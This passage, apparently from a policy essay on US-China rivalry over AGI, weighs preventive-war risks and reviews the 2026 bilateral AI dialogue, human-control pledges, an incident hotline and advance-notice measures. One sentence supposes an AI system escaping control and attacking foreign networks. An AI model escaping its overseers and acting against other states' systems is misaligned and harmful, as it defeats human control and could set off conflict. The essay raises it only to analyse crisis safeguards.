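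The correction would be smaller for leaders who believed that a victorious rival would destroy their country anyway, because they would expect the same loss from waiting. For the United States and China, though, the correction is a strong reason to accept Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that war over AGI is unlikely. It also means that an attack is most plausible when the target cannot retaliate, or when the attack is so limited that the attacker expects no nuclear response.

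### What talks between Washington and Beijing could change

The two governments have begun to discuss some of these dangers. Trump and Xi talked about AI in Beijing in May 2026. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to a formal "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the aims were for the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgement in command, and alert each other directly to serious incidents.

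After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him and China's state news agency, which reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. A shared commitment to human control would reduce the danger of a flash war, but it would do less to stop a preventive attack, which human leaders could order after long deliberation.

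The incident channel could help more. If an AI system escaped control and attacked foreign networks, a prompt call might keep the victim from mistaking the attack for the start of a war. The victim's government would still have to decide whether to believe the caller, and the channel would not reveal a secret programme that was going well.

Exchanging test methods would likewise give neither side the other's test results. Brundage goes further and suggests that the two sides give advance notice of major model releases and large gains in capability, and visit each other's research facilities. These measures could give a declining state some of the warning it lacks in the hidden case. Even a 50 per cent chance of noticing the shift in time raises the threshold for attack to 33 per cent, which is enough to keep the more worried of the two governments from attacking.
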